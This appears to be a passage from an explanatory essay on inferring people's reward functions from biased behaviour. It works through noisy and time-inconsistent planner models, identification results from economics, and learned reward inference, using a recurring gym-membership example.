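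They also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to create models of the players that varied in accuracy. With more accurate models, the researchers could more accurately infer the location of the landing pad the players were aiming for.

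This is good evidence that improving a model of people helps. But in each experiment the program had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. It therefore had little opportunity to make the kind of error seen in the gym example, where a mistake about planning led to the inference that people like paying.

### Mistakes that repeat

The soft, hard and average models all assume that the noise in each choice is independent of the noise in earlier ones. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of someone who walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. If the watcher knows the reward, those four walks don't make the longer route any more likely under the standard model, which still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day.

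When the reward is unknown, assuming independent noise makes an observer overconfident. Suppose route A is either better or worse than route B by 1, with equal probability, and the person takes A on four days. At β = 1, independent noise makes the odds 55 to 1 that A is better. If the person instead chose a route once by softmax and then stuck to it, the odds are only 2.7 to 1, because the last three days add no new evidence.

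Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax rule to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

J(π) is the expected discounted reward of following the policy π. It includes losses from any random mistakes in that policy but no entropy bonus. Each action the watcher sees changes the probabilities of the possible policies, so the watcher can learn a person's habits without changing the reward.

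They tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their model predicted real players far more accurately than the standard one. It did about as well as a model trained on far more data to imitate people, and it adapted to each player within an episode of less than three minutes.

The researchers knew the reward in these tests, so the results show an improvement in predicting behaviour rather than in inferring what people want. In the gym example, the change would make the watcher less confident about a member who repeatedly goes home, but the watcher still wouldn't conclude that the member wants to exercise, because the model still assigns higher probability to better policies.

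### Can fitting β make up for a bias?

An easier remedy is to keep the maximum-entropy model and estimate β from data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested this in gridworlds where the colour of each square determined its reward. The program first estimated β from a simulated person's demonstrations, five for each of four known reward functions. It then used five demonstrations for an unknown reward function to choose among 1,000 candidates.

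When the person's only fault was heavy softmax noise, the fitted β gave much better results than a default of 1 and did about as well as the true value. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless, which applies when the watcher knows the policy exactly and can scale the reward freely. With five demonstrations and a limited set of candidates, β also determines how much weight the program gives each action.

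Again, guessing β too high did more harm than guessing it too low, because the probability of a slip under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. If the person never slips, the true reward remains among the best-fitting rewards at any β, and a low guess only makes the program less certain.

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated three biases, adding softmax noise at β = 1 to each. Fitting β reduced the loss from acting on the inferred reward when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It made little difference when they were optimistic or pessimistic about chance. Even where fitting helped, a program given the correct bias often did much better.

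The short-sighted people are the closest to the naive gym member. When their discount factor was only 0.1, the soft-optimal model fitted their behaviour almost perfectly, and the fitted β hardly varied from one reward to another. But many different rewards fitted almost equally well, so the program could not identify the true one. A researcher might still take the close fit and the stable β as signs that the model was right.

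In the gym example, lowering β slows the error without changing its direction. With β = 1, the visit on which the member goes home reduces the watcher's probability that exercise is worth 14 from 50% to almost zero. With β = 0.1, the same visit reduces it to 27%, and after ten visits, seven of which end at home without exercise, the probability is about 0.5%. The fitted β makes the watcher appropriately cautious when data are scarce, but a long record still leads to the wrong answer.

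Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons for each of five known rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. The fitted β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was small and relied on people pursuing rewards that the researchers gave them. It is hard to calibrate β this way when someone goes to a gym for their own reasons.

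With several demonstrators, a modeller can give each person a separate β. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with their own, which doesn't assume any particular kind of noise. Their method takes an upper limit on how much reward each person loses relative to the best policy, and keeps only the rewards consistent with every limit.

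They proved that for some sets of demonstrations, their method can come as close as desired to rewards under which the truly optimal policy is best, while the error of every maximum-entropy estimate stays above a fixed amount. They chose these demonstrations to make the point, so the proof doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But the problem has a general cause, which is that maximum likelihood tends to give higher rewards to whatever people do often, even if it isn't good for them.

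A separate β for each gym member therefore wouldn't help if most of them were naive. They usually go home, and at any positive β this counts as evidence that going home is better. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues' method doesn't assume that the more common choice is better, but it needs a correct upper limit on how much reward each member loses. With γ = 1, the naive member gets about 2 out of a possible 13, so the limit would have to be at least 11. A watcher who didn't already know how much the member values exercise would have no reason to set it that high.

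## Can an inconsistent future self be modelled, and the reward still recovered?

A modeller who suspects that gym members are time-inconsistent can build the inconsistency into the behavioural model instead of adjusting the noise. For example, if the modeller knows that a member is naive and discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, that buying costs 1 and that going home is worth 0, the modeller can work out from the member's choices that the effort is exactly 16 and the benefits exactly 30. But the modeller has to establish these facts first, and a mistake about one of them can produce very different rewards that fit the same choices equally well.

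### Planners that are noisy but don't expect to be

Skalse and Abate built softmax versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute planners, which they call Boltzmann-naive, Boltzmann-sophisticated and Boltzmann-resolute. Each planner applies the softmax rule to its own Q-function. Let d(t) be the weight of a reward t steps away, which is 1/(1 + t) in the gym example. Let V^{π,n}(s') be the expected reward from state s' onward under policy π, with the first of those rewards weighted by d(n), the next by d(n + 1), and so on. Then

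$$Q_{\text{naive}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + \max_\pi V^{\pi,1}(s')\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{soph}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + V^{\sigma,1}(s')\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{res}}(s,t,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(t)\,R(s,a) + \max_\pi V^{\pi,t+1}(s')\big]$$

Here σ is the policy of always taking the action that looks best at the moment of choosing, and t is the time since the start.

All three choose with noise but expect their later choices to be free of it. A sophisticated member with the original rewards foresees that their bias will make going home look better than exercising. They therefore expect to go home every time, but noise leads them to exercise on 27% of visits.

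Because of this, a tiny change in reward can change their behaviour sharply. Suppose the benefits of exercise are just under 32 instead of 30. At the gym, exercising is then slightly worse than going home, so the member expects to go home, values the membership at −1 and buys it 27% of the time at β = 1. If the benefits are just over 32, the member expects to exercise, values the membership at 1.67 and buys it 84% of the time. In both cases, though, they actually exercise on about half of their visits. A member who foresaw the noise would value the membership at about 0.33 either way. At exactly 32 the two options tie, and Skalse and Abate have to add a rule that the planner expects to choose evenly between them. Without it, there would be several sophisticated policies with different Q-functions.

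The published formula for the resolute planner omits the d(t) in front of R. Without it, a resolute member at the gym would count the effort as 16 and the benefits as 10, and would go home. This contradicts the paper's description of a resolute member, who buys and then exercises, so the omission must be a slip. With d(t) included, the planner's choices become noisier over time, because all the values shrink. After 99 steps, an option that is better by 14 would be worth only 0.14 more, and the planner would choose it 53% of the time. Dividing the Q-function by d(t) would prevent this.

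A resolute planner can also act differently in the same state depending on when it arrives. Suppose the state offers a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later. If the planner is there at the start, these are worth 2 and 1.5, so it takes the 2. If it arrives two steps later, they are worth 0.67 and 0.75 when discounted from the start, so it waits for the 3. A record of only states and actions would mix the two cases, making a steady plan look like noise.

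### What their choices reveal

For a consistent softmax planner who uses the hard value, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Skalse and Abate proved similar results for naive and sophisticated planners. Two rewards produce the same behaviour when their Q-functions differ by an amount that depends only on the state, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Which rewards meet this condition depends on how the planner discounts and what it expects to do later. There is no general formula like γΦ(s') − Φ(s), but a modeller can work out the equivalent rewards backward from the last step.

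For example, suppose a second naive member values joining 15 more than the first does, and being at the gym 30 less, whatever they do there. Before buying, a naive member counts the 30 as 15, so the two differences cancel. At the gym, the 30 applies to both options and doesn't affect the choice, so the two members behave identically. But the undiscounted total from buying and exercising is 13 for the first member and −2 for the second. An assistant maximising undiscounted reward would have to send the first member to the gym and keep the second at home, but it couldn't tell from their choices which was which.

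Skalse and Abate proved that this problem arises for all three planners in almost any environment that ends within a fixed number of steps. For any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, relative to a reward now.

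In the gym example, that exception is γ = 1/2, but the inference can fail even there. Someone whose enjoyment of joining is 1, effort is 4 and benefits are 6 behaves just like the original naive member. With γ = 1/2, buying a membership is optimal for this person but not for the original member. Skalse and Abate proved that, for any non-exponential discount function, some environments have this problem at every γ.

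The results assume a limit on the length of the problem because hyperbolic weights shrink too slowly. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so a reward of 1 at every step forever would have infinite value.

As with the earlier theorems about a wrong discount factor, these are worst cases, and a few reliable facts can rule them out. Suppose the modeller knows that going home is worth 0 and buying costs 1. Let e be the effort and j the benefits. At β = 1, the naive member's 27% of visits with exercise and 73% rate of buying imply

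$$-e + \frac{j}{2} = -1, \qquad -1 - \frac{e}{2} + \frac{j}{3} = 1$$

The only solution is e = 16 and j = 30, which are the true values. The modeller still had to know that k = 1, though. Other values of k fit the same two frequencies perfectly:

| Assumed k | Inferred effort | Inferred benefits | Benefits minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 48 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 30 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 26.25 | 16.5 |

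The inferred effort varies by more than a factor of three, but the difference between benefits and effort hardly changes. An assistant that did not discount rewards would recommend exercise in every case. A modeller may therefore be able to give good advice without knowing exactly how strongly the person discounts.

Assuming the wrong kind of planner causes a larger error. If the modeller treats the naive member as Boltzmann-sophisticated, the model implies that the member expected to go home, so only a liking for paying can explain the purchases. The inferred reward for buying is then +1, the same error that results from using the hard value and modelling no inconsistency.

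The choices of a member who really is Boltzmann-sophisticated reveal too little to recover the reward. The member expects to go home rather than exercise, so their decision to buy doesn't depend on the value of exercise. Their record fits an effort of 16 with benefits of 30, but it also fits an effort of 1 with no benefits. If they foresaw their own noise, as in the model by Evans and colleagues, the chance that it would lead them to exercise would make the membership more attractive, and their purchases would reveal something about the benefits.

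### Present bias in the economists' model

Economists usually model time inconsistency with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A reward now has weight 1, and a reward t steps away has weight ργ^t, where ρ is the present-bias factor.

Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, added hyperbolic discounting to the dynamic discrete choice model with Gumbel taste shocks. Their model includes both the person's actual present-bias factor, ρ, and the factor they expect to have in future, ρ̃. A sophisticated person predicts their bias correctly (ρ̃ = ρ), a completely naive person expects to have no bias later (ρ̃ = 1), and a partially naive person is in between.

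The model needs three values for each action:

$$W(s,a) = R(s,a) + \rho\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

$$Z(s,a) = R(s,a) + \tilde\rho\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

$$L(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

W is the value to the person choosing now, and its softmax gives the choices an observer sees. Z is the value the person thinks their future self will use, so its softmax gives P̃, the probabilities they expect for their future choices. L is the long-run value, without present bias. A person deciding today about two later steps applies ρ to both, so present bias doesn't affect how they trade one off against the other.

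With shocks that average zero, Fang and Wang's equation for the value of a future state is equivalent to

$$V(s) = \sum_a \tilde P(a \mid s)\,L(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}H\big(\tilde P(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The person expects to choose by Z but judges the results by L. For a completely naive person, Z and L are the same, and V is the ordinary soft value. The entropy term from the maximum-entropy model remains at every degree of naivety, so the person foresees their own noise, or thinks they do, and counts it as a gain.

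Suppose ρ = 1/2, γ = 1 and β = 1, with the original gym rewards. At the gym, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the member exercises on 27% of visits, as before. How often they buy depends on what they expect:

| Expected present-bias factor ρ̃ | Expected chance of exercising | Value of being at the gym | Chance of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 27% | 4.35 | 76% |
| 0.55 | 62% | 9.38 | 98% |
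| 1 (naive) | over 99.9% | 14.00 | 99.8% |

The sophisticated member buys 76% of the time despite knowing they will usually go home. Before the purchase, they see each workout as a gain of 14 in long-run terms, so even a 27% chance of one is worth having. A sophisticated member who didn't foresee the noise in their own later choices would buy only 27% of the time.

If buying costs something, a soft-optimal person who exercises on 27% of visits must buy less than 58% of the time. The sophisticated member here buys much more often than that. Frequent purchases and rare visits are therefore evidence of inconsistency, but they don't show that the member is wrong about how they will behave.

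### Two members with the same record

The modeller needs to know whether the member is naive, because the answer can change the inferred reward by a factor of nearly three. Suppose members buy 76% of the time and exercise on 27% of visits, and the modeller already knows that ρ = 1/2, γ = 1, β = 1 and the price is 1. These rates are fitted exactly by an effort of 16 and benefits of 30 if members are sophisticated, or by an effort of 6.3 and benefits of 10.7 if they are completely naive.

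This is a case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Ruling out their absurd planners wouldn't solve it, because many real people are naive and many are sophisticated. Preferring the simpler explanation wouldn't help either. In Fang and Wang's model, the programs for the two planners are almost the same length, because they differ only in whether they use ρ or 1 for the future self.

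Fang and Wang tried to settle the question with additional data. They studied women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, a breast X-ray that can detect cancer early. Nearly 25% of the women had the test less often than medical advice recommended. In the model, a mammogram has an immediate downside, mostly its unpleasantness rather than its price, and can lower the chance of dying or being in bad health two years later.

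To separate impatience from dislike of the test, they looked for facts that change a woman's prospects without changing how she feels about having a mammogram now. One was whether her mother had died by the age of 70. A difference in choices between two otherwise similar women should then reflect how much they care about the future. This assumption is open to question, since a mother's early death could also make the test more frightening.

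They estimated ρ at about 0.72 and ρ̃ at about 0.99, which suggests that the women were present-biased and almost completely unaware of it. In the journal version, Fang and Wang (2015) claimed that almost any data set their model could generate would determine ρ, ρ̃ and γ. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the proof of this claim fails.

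The proof relied on having more equations than unknowns, in which case almost no conceivable data set fits any values of the unknowns. Fang and Wang reasoned that because the model had generated the data, at least one set of values must fit, so the true values must be the only ones. But the data sets that the model can generate are among the rare exceptions, which the theorem they used doesn't cover.

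Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with a model in which three measurements each equal the sum of the same two unknown numbers. Almost no data set fits the model, because three arbitrary measurements will almost never agree. Even when they do, they determine only the sum, not the two numbers.

The correction removes the reason for thinking that no other combination would fit the women's choices as well as 0.72 and 0.99, but it doesn't show that those values are wrong. Abbring and Daljord left open whether data of this kind can determine partial naivety. In later work on sophisticated planners, Abbring and colleagues thought Fang and Wang's model might still have a unique answer.

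### Changing the future without changing the present

The idea behind Fang and Wang's data is sound, and it works best near the end of a problem. Suppose everyone who exercises gets a voucher that they can use or ignore at the next step, which is the last. At one gym branch the voucher is for a sauna, and at another it is for a cold bath. The branches and their members are otherwise alike, and ignoring a voucher is worth 0.

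If members use 95% of the sauna vouchers and 50% of the bath vouchers, then at β = 1 the soft values are −log 0.05 = 3.00 and −log 0.5 = 0.69. The sauna voucher's value is therefore 2.30 higher when the time comes to use it. If the odds of exercising are 3.16 times as high at the branch with the sauna, members count this difference as log 3.16 = 1.15 at the time of the workout. They give the next step half the weight of the present one, so ργ = 1/2.

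This works for both naive and sophisticated members, because nothing follows the use of the voucher, so present bias cannot affect that use. The modeller doesn't need to know the effort or benefits of exercise, which are the same at both branches. But the method gives only the product ργ. To separate ρ from γ, the modeller needs an earlier choice, because the weight is multiplied by ργ between now and the next step and by γ between the next step and the one after.

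Abbring and colleagues proved that two comparisons of this kind can be enough for sophisticated people. Apart from some special cases, the two comparisons narrow ρ and γ to a finite list of pairs, and each pair implies a single reward function. In a problem with three steps, the list has at most one entry if the comparisons meet some further conditions. In a problem that goes on forever, it can have as many entries as the square of the number of states.

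They applied this to purchases of margarine. The price of a rival brand shouldn't affect how much someone enjoys the brand they buy today. But people tend to stick with what they bought last, so the rival's price can affect how well off they will be later. With 120 combinations of prices and past purchases, the theorem allows up to 14,400 pairs from two comparisons, but the data contained about 3,400 comparisons that could narrow them down. Daljord computed the estimates, but the paper omits them because the co-authors could no longer access the data and did not have clearance to publish the results.

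Other economists have found different conditions that give a single answer:

- Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses the way choices change as a known last step approaches. The person must be sophisticated, the rewards must stay the same over time, and some pairs of actions must give the same immediate reward.
- Levy and Schiraldi (2020), in *Identification of intertemporal preferences in history-dependent dynamic discrete choice models*, use situations in which people's past affects their present rewards or options.
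- Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, allow a population to contain consistent, naive and sophisticated people. Their conditions give exact answers for the consistent and sophisticated types, but only a range of possible answers for naive and partially sophisticated people.

Mahajan and colleagues applied their model to households in rural Odisha, India, that could get insecticide-treated mosquito nets. They estimated that about two-thirds of the sample was time-inconsistent, and that present bias made people underinvest in nets, with losses of about four times the price of a net. A model that assumed a time-consistent planner would have to attribute the same low demand to people valuing malaria prevention less.

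A sophisticated person correctly predicts how they will choose, so an analyst can infer their expectations from their recorded choices. Naive people are harder to study because they expect to choose differently from how they really do, and the record doesn't directly show those expectations. Tsubota says that for this reason ρ̃ would not be identifiable in a model with partial naivety.

### Asking people what they expect

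Asking people how they expect to behave could fill this gap. Fang and Wang mention earlier work by Mahajan and Tarozzi that uses such expectations to estimate hyperbolic discounting. In the gym example, the sophisticated member with benefits of 30 would expect to exercise on 27% of visits, and the naive one with benefits of 10.7 would expect to exercise on 99%. People may exaggerate their good intentions to a researcher, but even a rough answer would separate these two members, which no amount of additional data on purchases and visits could do.

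Offering a commitment also distinguishes the two members. Suppose both can buy a membership that enforces attendance, at the same price of 1. The sophisticated member now gets 14 in long-run value instead of 4.35, and their chance of buying rises from 76% to 99.8%. The naive member expects to exercise anyway, so their chance of buying stays at 76%. Abbring and colleagues also recommend looking at such choices, and knew of no earlier work that had formally used them to identify a dynamic discrete choice model.

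Commitments are less useful for measuring how strong the bias is. Suppose the modeller knows that the member is sophisticated, that γ = 1 and β = 1, and that the price is 1, but not ρ, e or j. Sales of the enforced membership reveal that ρ(j − e) = 7, and visits to the ordinary gym reveal that ρj − e = −1. Sales of the ordinary membership provide a third equation:

$$\text{worth of buying} = -1 + 0.27 \times \rho(j-e) + 0.58\,\rho$$

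The modeller already knows ρ(j − e), so only the last term gives new information about ρ. That term is the entropy of the member's choice at the gym, discounted by the present bias. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the chance of buying only from 76% to 78%, but it raises the inferred benefits from 30 to 37. The modeller would need nearly 2,000 purchases to tell the two values of ρ apart, even if they knew the other two frequencies exactly.

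If the member's skipped workouts are mistakes that bring no benefit, the entropy term disappears and ρ drops out of the equation, so any value of ρ below 1 fits all three frequencies exactly. The estimate of present bias would therefore depend entirely on the assumption that noise in later choices is a gain. A comparison like the one with the vouchers measures ρ better and would complement the commitment offer, which shows whether the member knows about the bias.

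### Learning the planner from known rewards

A modeller can also study people in tasks with known rewards and use the results to interpret behaviour in other tasks. Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict people's policies from known reward functions. The network was designed for planning, so it could learn a biased way of planning from the examples. To interpret new behaviour, the algorithm adjusted a guess at the reward until the network's predicted policy matched the real one. This approach has worked only in problems small enough for the program to list every state.

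*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) learns to predict reward directly from behaviour, without a model of planning. One network turns a set of recorded trajectories into a summary of the task. Another uses that summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared error on tasks with known rewards. The known rewards can be for states that people never visited, which helps if a machine will later enter states that people avoided.

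This method doesn't require people to try to maximise reward. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that people often use gestures to show what they want, and a network can learn to interpret those in the same way. The method performed close to the maximum on a test that Shah and colleagues designed for biased behaviour. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

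They also proved that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method gives the best possible predictions for people like those in the training data. But those predictions can still be wrong. Suppose half the people in the training data are the sophisticated members with benefits of 30, and half are the naive ones with benefits of 10.7. Their records look the same, so the network would learn to predict the average, about 20, which is wrong for everyone. If it is then used on mostly naive people, it will overestimate how much they benefit from exercise, and their choices won't reveal the error.

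It is also hard to find tasks that have known rewards and bring out the same biases as ordinary life. If people earn points for reaching a goal in a game, but the points turn into money only at the end of the session, collecting them early brings no immediate pleasure and the players may show little present bias. A network trained on that game could then treat gym members as much more consistent than they are. A better training set would come from tasks with real effort now and real benefits later, done by people whose valuations the researcher already has good reason to trust.

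### Starting from beliefs about common biases

Without such data, a modeller can assign a prior probability to each kind of planner and each reward, then update them by Bayes' rule. Evans and colleagues did this for the person on the way to the café. This method is better than assuming one planner with certainty, because the result includes the remaining uncertainty.

The conclusion still depends partly on the prior. Suppose the modeller initially considers the sophisticated explanation with benefits of 30 twice as likely as the naive one with benefits of 10.7. Both give the same probability to every purchase and visit, so the odds will still be two to one after a million observations. Offering the enforced membership would change the odds quickly. After ten offers, each followed by a purchase, they would be about 30 to one.

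A prior based on evidence about real people is therefore most useful when the modeller also has, or can collect, observations that distinguish the planners. Estimates like the two-thirds from Odisha could be a starting point, although they come from one population and one kind of decision. A vague prior over many biases can be unsafe, because if it includes planners who prefer whatever harms them, the observed choices can support opposite rewards equally well.

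### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

People may also be inconsistent because they look only a few steps ahead, a case that Skalse and Abate's results also cover. Suppose someone considering a gym membership counts only the present step and the next one. Before buying, they count the effort of exercise but not the benefits, so the membership is worth −1 to them, and at β = 1 they buy it 27% of the time. At the gym, they count the benefits too, so exercise is worth 14 and they almost always exercise.

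The naive hyperbolic member shows the opposite reversal, buying and then staying away. A modeller who fits the maximum-entropy model with γ = 1 would infer that joining costs 15, since only a high price could explain why people avoid something they enjoy so much. These people would use a free trial if they were given one.

How far people look ahead also varies with the situation. In their work on human foresight, Kim and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure makes planning shallower and that people stop considering a course of action when it involves a large loss. They built a model that infers both a reward function and a planning depth that varies from state to state.

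The model has several policies that share one reward function. Each policy learns from the rewards over a fixed number of steps, called its depth, and uses its own learned estimate of the value of everything after that. A router network assigns a probability to each depth based on the current state, and the model's prediction is the average of the policies' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. To learn the reward, the researchers used adversarial training, in which one part of the program is trained to distinguish human behaviour from the policies' behaviour. They then held the policies fixed and trained the router to make the recorded human actions as probable as possible.

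They tested the model on two real-time games. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road with traffic within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, using data from an earlier study. The planning depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, for the drivers. The researchers kept back some maps and traffic scenarios for testing. On these, the model's most probable action matched the participant's more often than that of a standard adversarial method with no limit on planning depth:

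| Game | Standard method | State-dependent foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Overtaking on the highway | 62.9% | 71.8% |

The inferred depths also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity (a tendency to act without thinking). This makes it more plausible that the depths describe something real about people.

The model predicts actions better, but this doesn't establish that its inferred rewards are more accurate. Kim and colleagues report that their shared reward agrees with the one from the standard method, so most of the gain seems to come from a better account of planning. The model also assumes that a participant's reward stays the same while their foresight changes. If a driver cares more about safety when a car is close, the router could represent that as a change in planning depth, and the fit alone wouldn't reveal the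 mistake.
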